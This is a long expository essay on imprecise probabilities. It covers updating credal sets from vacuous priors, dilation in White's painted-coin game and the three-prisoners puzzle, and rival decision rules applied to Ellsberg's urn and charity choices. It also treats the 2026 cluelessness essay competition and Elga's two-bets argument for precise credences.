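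Removing only the two extreme models doesn't help, because the set still contains every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1. One of the remaining models starts with odds of 1 to 10¹⁰⁰³ on "all green", and after a thousand green marbles it still gives "all green" a probability of only about one in a thousand.

A set of models can learn from evidence that refutes a hypothesis. If someone draws a red marble, the model that was certain of "all green" drops out and every other model puts "all green" at 0. The trouble arises with evidence that both hypotheses allow. Gong and Meng (2017) prove a general version of this in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. If an event has bounds of 0 and 1, and every model gives the evidence at least some fixed probability above zero, the event still has bounds of 0 and 1 afterwards. Drawing a green marble from Rinard's urn meets the condition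 on the evidence, since every model gives it a probability of at least 0.1.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that a coin's next toss is heads, yet it learns from the tosses. The theorem does not apply to it because its priors include ones that make heads arbitrarily improbable, so the probability of heads has no fixed minimum above 0. The model still makes substantial assumptions about the coin's bias. With s = 2, none of its priors gives more than a 20% chance that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

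A single distribution can also fail to learn, though in a narrower way. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. It compares the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Someone who looks for swans only in Raleigh will never change the ratio between their credences in the two, however many white swans they see. Popper thought this result "shattering" for Bayesian accounts of learning. A Bayesian can reply that the observer should look outside Raleigh. The vacuous set has no such remedy, because drawing more marbles is already the right way to investigate the urn.

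### Whether anyone should start from 0 to 1

Walley accepted that someone who starts with the vacuous set learns nothing from evidence. He considered the set a "rather trivial" model of complete ignorance, which is itself a rather trivial state, and thought nobody should expect it to be useful in practice. He recommended near-vacuous priors because these can lead to reasonable conclusions.

Rinard goes further and argues that the vacuous set is never a rational response to a lack of evidence. Her argument from learning, given above, is that after four billion green marbles, a person should at least think "all green" more likely than not. Her other argument compares an urn known to be all green with one whose contents are unknown, and it rules out any model that assigns probability 1 to green for the unknown urn.

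A defender might give up only those models. Rinard answers with a third urn of a million marbles, all green except one. People should also be more confident of green from this urn than from the unknown one, so every model must give green from the unknown urn a probability below 0.999999. Miriam Schoenfield reached a similar conclusion from logic alone. "The next two marbles are green" implies "the next marble is green" but not the other way round, so a person with no evidence should be more confident of the second claim. This rules out any model that gives that claim a probability of 0.

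The range from 0 to 1 was attractive because leaving out a probability seemed to rule it out. Rinard replies by distinguishing credences from chances, as Carr also does, and uses a case from Joyce. Suppose a fair coin toss has selected one of two urns, one all blue and one all red. The chance of drawing blue is now either 0 or 1, but the right credence is exactly 0.5. Holding that single credence doesn't rule out a chance of 0 or 1. Similarly, someone whose lowest credence in "all green" is 0.01 hasn't ruled out that the urn contains nine white marbles for every green one.

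This rules out the vacuous set as a general answer to ignorance, but it doesn't identify a better starting set. The lower bound determines how much evidence it takes to persuade someone. With a lower bound of 0.01, two green marbles bring every model to at least one half. With a lower bound of one in a million, it takes six. Rinard suggests using a range such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 to mean only that the person's credence lies nowhere outside it, without any claim about the numbers inside. Such a range still allows learning, since five green marbles raise its lower end to one half. A wider range is safer as an outer bound on the person's opinion, but it takes more evidence to give a useful answer.

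### Discarding models that predicted badly

Another response keeps the vacuous set and changes the updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches such a rule, inspired by work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, which discards the models that gave the evidence an extremely small probability. The model most confident that only one marble in ten is green gave two green marbles in a row a probability of 0.01, while the model certain of "all green" gave them probability 1. With a cutoff of 5%, the rule discards every model that gave the whole record less than 5% of the probability that the best model gave it, and conditions the rest. (Some machine-learning systems use the same kind of comparison to decide which trained predictors to keep.)

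| Way of learning | Lower bound after 1 green marble | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, starting from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard rule, starting from 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 5% cutoff, starting from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.1% cutoff, starting from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The cutoff also removes the standard rule's sensitivity to tiny differences in the starting lower bound. Lower bounds of zero and one in a trillion describe almost the same initial opinion, but under the standard rule, after twenty green marbles, the first is still zero and the second is above 0.99999. A cutoff removes the same models from both sets, so they give the same result.

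The result now depends on the cutoff instead of the lower bound, and the cutoff is no easier to justify. Two green marbles are enough to persuade someone who uses 5%, but they leave someone who uses 0.1% with no opinion. The rule must also be applied to all the draws together. Every model gives any single green marble a probability of at least 0.1, so a person who applied the 5% cutoff to each draw separately would never discard a model. They must therefore remember their original set and every draw. A discarded model may also have been right. If only one marble in ten is green, two draws will both be green 1% of the time, and the 5% cutoff will then give "all green" a probability of at least 0.81.

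Martin's method scores each hypothesis by how well it explains the data. It avoids the cutoff because it doesn't start from a set of priors. For this urn, it gives "all green" bounds of 0.9 to 1 after one green marble and 0.99 to 1 after two. These bounds come with a guarantee about how often the method misleads, but the method doesn't use anything the person already knew about the urn.

### The painted coin

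Dilation occurs when an event's probability bounds widen whichever result of an observation is learned. The philosopher Roger White (2010) made it famous with a game. White picks a proposition X about which the player knows little. White, who knows whether X is true, takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that the player can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. The player sees it land with "X" facing up and must judge how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

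Suppose the player's models give X probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7. They all agree that the coin is fair and that the toss has nothing to do with whether X is true. In a model that gives X probability x, the side marked "X" lands uppermost either because X is true and the coin landed heads, with probability x/2, or because X is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

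p(heads given "X" uppermost) = (x/2)/(1/2) = x

and p(heads given "not X" uppermost) = 1 − x.

| | Model with x = 0.2 | Model with x = 0.5 | Model with x = 0.7 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "X" lands uppermost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| "Not X" lands uppermost | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The player starts with a precise credence of 0.5 in heads and is certain to lose that precision. If they know nothing about X, so that its probability has bounds of 0 and 1, their credence in heads dilates to the full range from 0 to 1.

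The calculation is less strange for someone with a single credence. A person who is 90% confident of X and sees the "X" side facing up should be 90% confident of heads, because the coin landed heads exactly when X is true. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum (2015) suggest that dilation seems strange partly because learning that two claims are either both true or both false has unintuitive effects even for precise credences.

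Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial that shows where the original 0.5 came from. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enroll, and a fair coin decides who gets treatment I and who gets treatment II. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2 by symmetry. Once the coin has assigned treatment I to Tang, that probability becomes q, the unknown probability that a patient on treatment II improves more than one on treatment I. The earlier 1/2 was the average of q and 1 − q, which is 1/2 whatever q is, so it reflected knowledge of the coin but not of the treatments.

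Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation requires the result to be evidence for the event in some models and against it in others. In the painted coin, "X" uppermost is evidence for heads in models where X is more likely than not, and evidence against heads in models where it is less likely. If the set is convex and includes its extreme points, dilation also requires it to contain a model in which the result and the event are independent, here the model with x = 0.5. So if the player's models give X probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, dilation does not occur. The bounds on heads move to 0.6 and 0.8 when "X" shows and to 0.2 and 0.4 when "not X" shows, so the player still learns from the result, though imprecisely.

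Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, turned this into an exact test for convex sets of this kind. An observation dilates an event if and only if each possible result lowers the event's probability in all the models closest to the lower bound and raises it in all the models closest to the upper bound. Dilation therefore can't occur if the event and the observation are independent in every model.

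### White's objection

White thinks dilation refutes imprecise credences. He relies on Bas van Fraassen's 1984 Reflection Principle, which holds that a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to have later. A player who knows nothing about X knows that their credence in heads will be 0 to 1 after the toss, whichever side shows. The principle therefore requires it to be 0 to 1 before the toss, but everyone agrees that it should be 0.5 for a fair coin. White concludes that the player should have had a precise credence in X from the start.

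Joyce replies that each model in the set satisfies the principle. In the model with x = 0.7, heads will have probability 0.7 if "X" shows and 0.3 if "not X" shows. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, as it is for every other value of x. Joyce, like Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, adds that the two later states of belief differ. Both give heads a range of 0 to 1, but the models that give heads a high probability after "X" give it a low one after "not X". The objection compares intervals, which omit this connection, just as they omitted the one between blue and yellow marbles in Ellsberg's urn.

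In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle, so its defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational credences in White's game are precise. The dispute depends on how to extend a principle about single credences to sets. The principle holds for each model in every case of dilation, as a theorem of probability. It fails in White's game when applied to the interval as a whole, but people who think the interval only summarizes the set have little reason to accept the principle in that form.

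Joyce also denies that the side that shows is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. He says one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because their connection is unknown. White's intuition that seeing "X" on top tells the player nothing about heads fits the case of independence, which would require X to have a probability of exactly 0.5.

Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. With a single distribution, two events are independent if learning one leaves the other's probability unchanged. With a set, learning one event may leave the bounds on the other unchanged even though the two are dependent in many of the models, and one event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true. They call dilation improper when the set leaves out something the person knows about how the events are related. On their account,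 a player who knows that the announcement is irrelevant to the fair coin can avoid dilation by choosing a set that respects this, while still treating the two as dependent. The disagreement is then about which set fits the story, and it doesn't count against sets in general.

The distinction is useful, but it does not seem to support White's intuition in his own game. Once "X" shows, heads and X are either both true or both false, so a player who keeps heads at exactly 0.5 must also put X at exactly 0.5. The same holds if "not X" shows. Since one of the two must show, a model that started with a probability other than 0.5 for X can end at 0.5 in both cases only if it is not updated by conditioning.

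### Which credence should give way

Gong and Meng discuss a similar puzzle from the statistician Andrew Gelman that helps to explain the conflict. A champion boxer is about to fight a champion wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone tosses a fair coin. Afterwards a witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Either the probability of heads should widen from 0.5 to the range 0 to 1, or the probability that the boxer won should narrow from that range to 0.5.

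Gong and Meng argue that the answer depends on what the witness means. If the witness watched both events and happened to see them match, the report is ordinary evidence, and the standard rule's wide range for the coin is reasonable. If the witness means that the coin decides the fight, the report describes how the world works, and the boxer's chance of winning is 0.5. White's game is like the first case. The coin doesn't make X true, so there is no reason to move the player's credence in X to 0.5.

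Dempster's rule, the best-known alternative to the standard rule, gives the boxer a probability of 0.5. It calculates the upper probability of an event given the evidence by dividing the highest probability that any model gives to the event and the evidence together by the highest probability that any model gives to the evidence. The two maxima may come from different models. This means evidence can narrow bounds that start out vacuous, but Gong and Meng use an old puzzle about three prisoners to show the drawback.

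One of the prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name another prisoner who will die, and the guard, who never lies, names B. If C is the one to be paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named B or C, and the probability d of naming B is unknown. Given the guard's answer, A's chance of parole is d/(1 + d), which is 0 if d = 0, 1/3 if d = 1/2, and 1/2 if d = 1.

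| Rule | A's chance of parole before asking | After the guard names B | After the guard names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric rule is like Dempster's but takes the lowest probabilities instead of the highest, to get the lower bound. The standard rule dilates, but the other two can lead to a sure loss. Before the guard answers, someone using Dempster's rule would sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is paroled for 40 cents, and afterwards they would buy it back for 45 cents. They lose 5 cents whatever the guard says and whoever is paroled. The mistake is to assume that, whichever of B and C the guard names, he always names that prisoner when free to choose.

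Gong and Meng prove that the standard rule never leads to a sure loss of this kind, and that it cannot narrow an event's bounds for every possible result of an observation. They also prove that its bounds contain those of the other two rules when all three apply. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as a reason to study rules that do allow this guaranteed narrowing. But if a person could narrow the range whatever they learned, it is unclear why they couldn't narrow it before learning anything.

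Each of the standard rule's two ranges is correct by itself, but they aren't independent. If the guard's habit gives A no chance after he names B, it gives A a chance of 1/2 after he names C, so some pairs of values from the two ranges don't match any possible guard. In Gong and Meng's view, dilation is troubling if the bounds are meant to close in on some true probability, since more data should then narrow them. It matters much less if the bounds are betting prices, because a wider gap only means that the person declines more bets.

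*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) assigns confidences to confidences. It allows dilation at the lower levels but argues, partly from a conjecture, that the first-order confidences implied by the highest level effectively don't dilate. This approach requires weights on the models again, and someone who chose a set because no weights seemed justified may be unable to supply them.

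### When free information looks harmful

I.J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with a single distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free information before making a decision. For each possible result, the best choice after seeing it is at least as good as the choice they would have made without looking, so it is also at least as good on average over the results. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Good's result.

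In the painted coin example, suppose the player can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 on heads, and follows Walley's rule of paying no more than the lower probability. Before seeing the coin, they value the ticket at 50 cents, so they buy it and expect to gain 10 cents. If they look first, and their models give X probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7, they will pay at most 20 cents when "X" shows and at most 30 cents when "not X" shows, so they refuse the ticket either way. By their own valuation, they should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing the coin.

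No model in the set agrees with that:

| Probability of X in the model | Expected gain from buying without looking | Expected gain from looking, then following this model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| 0.5 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.7 | 10 cents | 15 cents |

In the model with x = 0.7, heads has probability 0.7 when "X" shows, so the ticket is worth 30 cents more than its price. When "not X" shows, heads has probability 0.3 and the ticket is worth less than its price, so declining is better. Each side shows half the time, so a player who looks and then follows this model gains 15 cents on average. The information harms the player only because they won't buy unless the ticket is worth more than its price in every model, and after the toss that is no longer true.

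If the player could commit to buying the ticket whatever the coin shows, every model would value that commitment at 10 cents, and looking at the coin would do no harm. Without a way to commit, they know that they will turn down a bet that all their models now favour. Bradley and Steele (2016) argue that Good's result in some sense partly survives for sets of probabilities. How much of it survives depends on how the player chooses when their models disagree. A rule that let them buy whenever some model favoured buying would not force them to refuse the ticket.

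## Choosing an action when the models disagree

The puzzling bets on Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones, come from two choices. Every bet pays $100 or nothing:

| Choice | Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | I | Red | 1/3 |
| First | II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Second | III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Second | IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

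Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose they were maximising expected value under one distribution, with probabilities r for red, b for blue and y for yellow:

- Preferring I to II requires r > b.
- Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

No distribution meets both requirements. How much someone values money makes no difference, because every bet has the same two possible results. But a person who ranks bets by their lowest probability of winning will choose this way, since 1/3 is higher than 0 in the first choice and 2/3 is higher than 1/3 in the second.

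The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects but by no means universal, and cites experiments by Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) that suggest it is rarer than researchers usually assume.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) think the pattern comes from suspicion of whoever offers the bet, which can also explain the preference for the fair coin over the untested one. Subjects may treat the urn as if the other side could rig it, and so expect few blue marbles when the bet is on blue and many when the bet is on "red or yellow". Ordinary precise probabilities can accommodate both fears, because the expected contents depend on the bet. If suspicion is the whole explanation, the pattern should fade once subjects can choose the colour themselves after someone has sealed the urn. The account explains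 why people choose as they do, but it doesn't show that someone who trusts the experimenter would be wrong to make the same choices.

### Five rules

With a single distribution, a person can simply take the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, the best option may differ from model to model. Suppose an event H has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a person must take one of four options:

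| Option | Expected value if P(H) = 0.3 | If P(H) = 0.5 | If P(H) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 if H happens | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B: 10 if H doesn't happen | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C: 4 for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: 2.5 for certain | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Γ-maximin, where Γ (gamma) is the set of models, picks the option whose lowest expected value across those models is highest. Here it picks C, because A and B each have an expected value as low as 3 under some model.

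Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest. An option's regret under a model is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option under the same model. If H has probability 0.7, A has the highest expected value, 7, so the regret is 3 for C and 4 for B. The rule again picks C.

Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every model. C beats D under every model, so D is rejected. No option beats A, B or C under every model, so all three are permissible.

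E-admissibility permits every option that is best under at least one model. A is best if H is more likely than not, and B is best if H is less likely than not. C is never best, because under every model at least one of A and B is worth 5 or more, which is more than C is worth.

Interval dominance compares only the bounds and rejects an option if its upper expected value is below another option's lower expected value. It rejects D and permits A, B and C.

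*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) credits Γ-maximin to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, maximality to Walley and E-admissibility to Levi. It also notes that all three rules average over the outcomes within each model, so they guard against having the wrong model but may still allow an action with a known risk of a severe loss.

### Where the rules come apart

Interval dominance and maximality agree about A, B, C and D, but Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a case where they don't. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The first has a higher expected value under every model, so maximality rejects the second. Interval dominance permits the second because its expected value could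 be as high as 2.78, and no option in the example guarantees an expected value above 2.35. It compares only these bounds, which don't show that the two options' expected values rise and fall together.

People also confuse Γ-maximin with minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that worst-case rules use an action's worst result, while regret compares a result with the best that was achievable, and that the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. If B is removed, Γ-maximin still picks C, but minimax regret now picks A, because A can fall short of C by at most 1, while C can fall short of A by 3. It is odd for a choice between A and C to depend on whether B is available.

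Researchers measure regret in two ways. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, compares each option with the best one under the same model. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares each option with the best one for the outcome that actually occurs, then averages over outcomes. With all four options available, C has a regret of 6 under every model by the second measure, while A and B can each reach 7. C is still the best choice here, although the two measures can disagree in other problems.

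Γ-maximin always gives definite advice, even to someone who knows nothing. If H could have any probability from 0 to 1, the rule would prefer a certain cent to a bet of $10 on H or a bet of $10 against it. Troffaes notes that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit fewer options as the credal set shrinks, so their advice becomes more definite as beliefs do. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that Γ-maximin makes people behave as if the worst estimate for every option were correct. In Mogensen's view, rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. (Some rules rank options by a weighted average of the two bounds. Equal weights give the midpoint rule.)

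### Options that are never best

Maximality permits C, although C is not optimal under any model in the set. This is the main reason to prefer E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative under at least one model in the set.

Mogensen gives two reasons for staying with maximality. One is that E-admissibility's verdict on C can't be determined by comparing C with the other options one at a time. E-admissibility permits C in a choice between A and C, because C is better than A when the probability of H is below 0.4, and it also permits C in a choice between B and C. But it forbids C when all three options are available, although neither A nor B is better than C under every model.

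Mogensen's other reason is Ellsberg's urn, where people very commonly choose bet I over II and bet IV over III, though no model makes both choices strictly better. This argument against E-admissibility is weaker than it looks, because E-admissibility permits these choices. Taken one at a time, each is best under some model: I if there are fewer than 30 blue marbles, and IV if there are more. Even if the person must choose both bets together, the pair I and IV ties for best in the model with exactly 30 blue marbles. But E-admissibility can't explain a definite preference for both I and IV.

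### Tossing a coin between two options

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the person gets A or B. If H has probability p, this plan is worth half of 10p plus half of 10(1 − p), which is 5 for every value of p. It beats C under every model, and all five rules now reject C:

| Rule | Permits, out of A, B, C and D | Permits once the coin toss is an option |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | C | Coin toss |
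| Minimax regret | C | Coin toss |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, coin toss |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, coin toss |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C | A, B, coin toss |

With the 90 marbles, someone who flips a fair coin and bets on blue if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails wins with probability 1/3 in every model, the same as a bet on red. The coin replaces unknown odds with known ones, as Howard Raiffa noted about a similar urn in 1961.

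The economist David Pearce proved a general version in 1984. Suppose a person has finitely many options and can randomise among them, and the credal set is convex and includes its extreme points. Then for any option that is not best under any model, a single mixture of the options does better under every model. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility select the same options when all such mixtures are available.

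This result depends on the set of models being convex. If the only two models gave H probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the coin toss would not be best under either, because A or B would be worth 7 in each case. Maximality would still permit the coin toss, since no mixture of the four options is worth more than 5 under both models.

Randomising isn't always possible. In Iskandar's health-economic models, the options are a list of treatment strategies that often can't be randomised, so a mixture is an option only if the analyst adds it. The coin toss is worth 5 only if every model treats the coin as independent of H.

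### Does maximality permit too much?

When the models disagree widely, maximality may rule out almost no options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jon Williamson argued in 2010 that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis because they leave options incomparable. The encyclopedia replies that representing such incomparability was one of the reasons for using sets. This is a fair defence of sets as a description of belief, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose.

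Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets that cost about $4.50 each. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. It seems that people who care only about doing the most good should choose the nets.

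But saving a life may also increase the future population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might damage the environment, and it might also speed up invention. Any of these effects could slightly change the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting that risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that figure, a donation that saves one life does more harm than good if it also raises the risk of extinction by more than about one in ten thousand trillion.

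Nobody has evidence about changes that small. If a reasonable credal set contains some models in which the nets do more good overall and others in which the wishes do, maximality permits either donation.

Mogensen concedes that no proof shows the set must be this wide, and relies on intuition for the claim. Mogensen argues only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct, and is still inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities. The argument needs some models in which Make-A-Wish ranks above the nets. Uncertainty about the nets' long-run effects isn't enough, because if those effects were equally likely to be good or bad in every model, they would cancel out and the nets would rank higher.

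E-admissibility agrees with maximality when these two charities are the only options, but it might forbid the Make-A-Wish donation when there are more. In a model where the nets do harm by causing overpopulation, for example, a family planning programme would probably do more good than granting wishes. If some other option beats Make-A-Wish in every model where Make-A-Wish beats the nets, then Make-A-Wish isn't the best option in any model, and E-admissibility rules it out. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist, because many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

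In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about everyday goals. For example, wandering blindly along a road is not safer than using the pavement under any plausible model. The rule gives no guidance only when the goal is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, so DiGiovanni attributes the problem to the goal. People can then choose among the permitted options for other reasons, such as a duty to address atrocities happening now or a moral rule against causing certain harms.

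This reply works for people who have other reasons to act on. The donor in Mogensen's example cares only about the total good, so for them DiGiovanni's proposal amounts to changing the goal. DiGiovanni accepts this, and thinks that if the evidence doesn't favour either charity, narrowing one's beliefs until one came out ahead would be motivated reasoning.

### The 2026 essay competition

In a later series of essays, DiGiovanni argued that people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions that they can't justify preferring any action to another by its total effect on welfare. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited critics to respond on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. They offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the 76 essays in August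 2026 and did not award the larger prize because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

A prize-winning essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes someone who has no idea whether X is true, so their models give it probabilities from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Maximality permits saving the one life, because each of the other options saves fewer lives in expectation under some model. Thornley finds this implausible, since under every model one of the other two options saves at least 50 lives in expectation. Flipping a coin to choose between those two saves 50 lives in expectation under every model.

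From this and Pearce's result, Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is best under no model, even if the person can't say which mixture beats it. Nothing can beat an option that is uniquely best under some model. An easy way to find such an option is to name the probabilities a person would give if forced to, and maximise expected value with them. Thornley says this is almost a return to using a single model.

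Thornley's practical example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. It could be the best option only if it did at least as much good as donating $4.99 or $5.01, and Thornley doubts that any amount of reflection would single out $5. One commenter objected that if a cent makes no difference, $5 ties with $4.99 and $5.01, and a tie doesn't show that the donation is never best. Another worried that the same test would rule out any donation to any charity. Thornley replied that extreme choices, such as giving away everything, would pass because nobody can give more.

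Clifton doubts that being best under one model is much reason to choose an option, because the same option may look terrible under another. Suppose there are two models and three options. Two of the options are each best under one model and terrible under the other, and ordinary morality favours them only weakly. The third is best under neither model, but ordinary morality strongly favours it. Clifton thinks the third option should at least be permissible. Thornley replies that it can be the wrong choice in terms of total welfare and still be permissible all things considered.

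Clifton also objected to the preference for coin tosses. A person who prefers the toss to C knows that once the coin has landed, whichever way it lands, they will hold A or B and will no longer prefer what they have to C. They must commit themselves in advance to a plan that they will later have no reason to prefer. One remedy would be to add models in which the coin and H are linked, so that the toss is no longer worth 5 in every model. Thornley replied that nobody who thought the matter over would believe in such a link. (A separate post from that week, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, compares these worries to radical scepticism, which would leave people with almost no beliefs if they held only what they could prove to a sceptic.)

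### Degrees of justification

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) argues against maximality. Suppose a group of people face a lifetime of torture. Doing nothing helps nobody, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, but if a tiny piece of new evidence turned that nanosecond of harm into a nanosecond of benefit, it would require action. Vinding finds it arbitrary that this last bit of evidence should decide the matter when all the rest had no effect, especially as nobody can say exactly where the bounds lie.

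Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. If A beats B under every model, the degree is 1. If neither beats the other in this way, a simple version is

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

where the midpoints and half-widths are those of each option's range of expected values. An option with a range of −1 to 100 is better than one with a range of −100 to 1 to degree 0.98, although maximality doesn't rank them. In the earlier example, A is better than C to degree 0.5. Vinding doesn't insist on this formula, only on the idea that justification comes in degrees.

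Vinding also describes a case in which all but one of the models strongly favour an option, and the outlier blocks it. A commenter replied that nothing in a credal set marks any member as an outlier. The set has no weights, so "nearly all the models" has no clear meaning unless someone adds weights. The torture case doesn't depend on counting models, since it compares a possible nanosecond of harm with a possible lifetime of benefit. Minimax regret gives the answer Vinding wants there, because doing nothing risks far larger regret than acting.

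The judges' most concrete objection to the formula was that adding the same background to both options can reverse its verdict. Vinding's own example has four models:

| Option | Expected value under the four models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four models, whichever option the person takes. Adding it doesn't change the difference in value between A and B under any model, but it turns a degree of 0.5 in favour of A into a degree of 0.5 in favour of B. Vinding replies that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that they may reflect a real disagreement about what the comparison should measure.

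One judge suggested looking instead at the differences between two options, and preferring A if its largest possible advantage over B exceeds its largest possible disadvantage. With two options, this is minimax regret. A shared background can't affect it, but its preferences can go round in circles:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

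X can beat Y by 2 and lose to it by only 1, and the same can be true of Y against Z and of Z against X. The judge wasn't sure this is a fatal flaw, because degrees of preference may not have to form a consistent ranking.

Another judge asked what the degrees measure, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question. The judges also doubted that the formula would help in the cases that started the debate. If nobody can tell whether a donation's best-case benefit to the far future is larger than its worst-case harm, nobody can tell whether the midpoint is positive or negative. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unclear, but expects far fewer than under maximality, particularly when one strategy has good arguments behind it and the other looks bad in nearly every respect.

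## The two-bets argument for a single probability

People who accept a bet only when its expected value is positive under every model in their set can turn down a guaranteed profit. Elga's famous argument against imprecise credences rests on this fact. It uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

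A bookmaker offers A, takes the answer, and immediately offers B. The person knows the whole arrangement in advance, learns nothing about H between the offers and doesn't change their mind about it. They care only about money, and each extra dollar matters to them as much as the last. Suppose their models give H probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Bets accepted | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Expected value |
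|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking bet B is the same as paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and taking bet A is the same as selling that ticket for $15. Someone who trades at Walley's prices would pay at most $2.50 for the ticket and would not sell it for less than $20, so they decline both bets and miss a guaranteed $5.

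A person who maximises expected value with a single credence p never declines both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. A narrower set of probabilities has the same problem, because the bookmaker can adjust the stakes. Someone with a range of 0.49 to 0.51 could decline to buy a $100 ticket for $49.50 and then decline to sell it for $50.50.

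Elga's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A perfectly rational person in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
2. If perfectly rational people can have imprecise credences, there must be an acceptable rule for how those credences limit their choices.
3. No acceptable rule for imprecise credences forbids rejecting both bets.
4. So perfectly rational people have precise credences.

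Elga doesn't argue further for the claim that rejecting both bets is irrational, but asks readers to picture someone doing it. Most of the paper tries to show that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids rejecting both.

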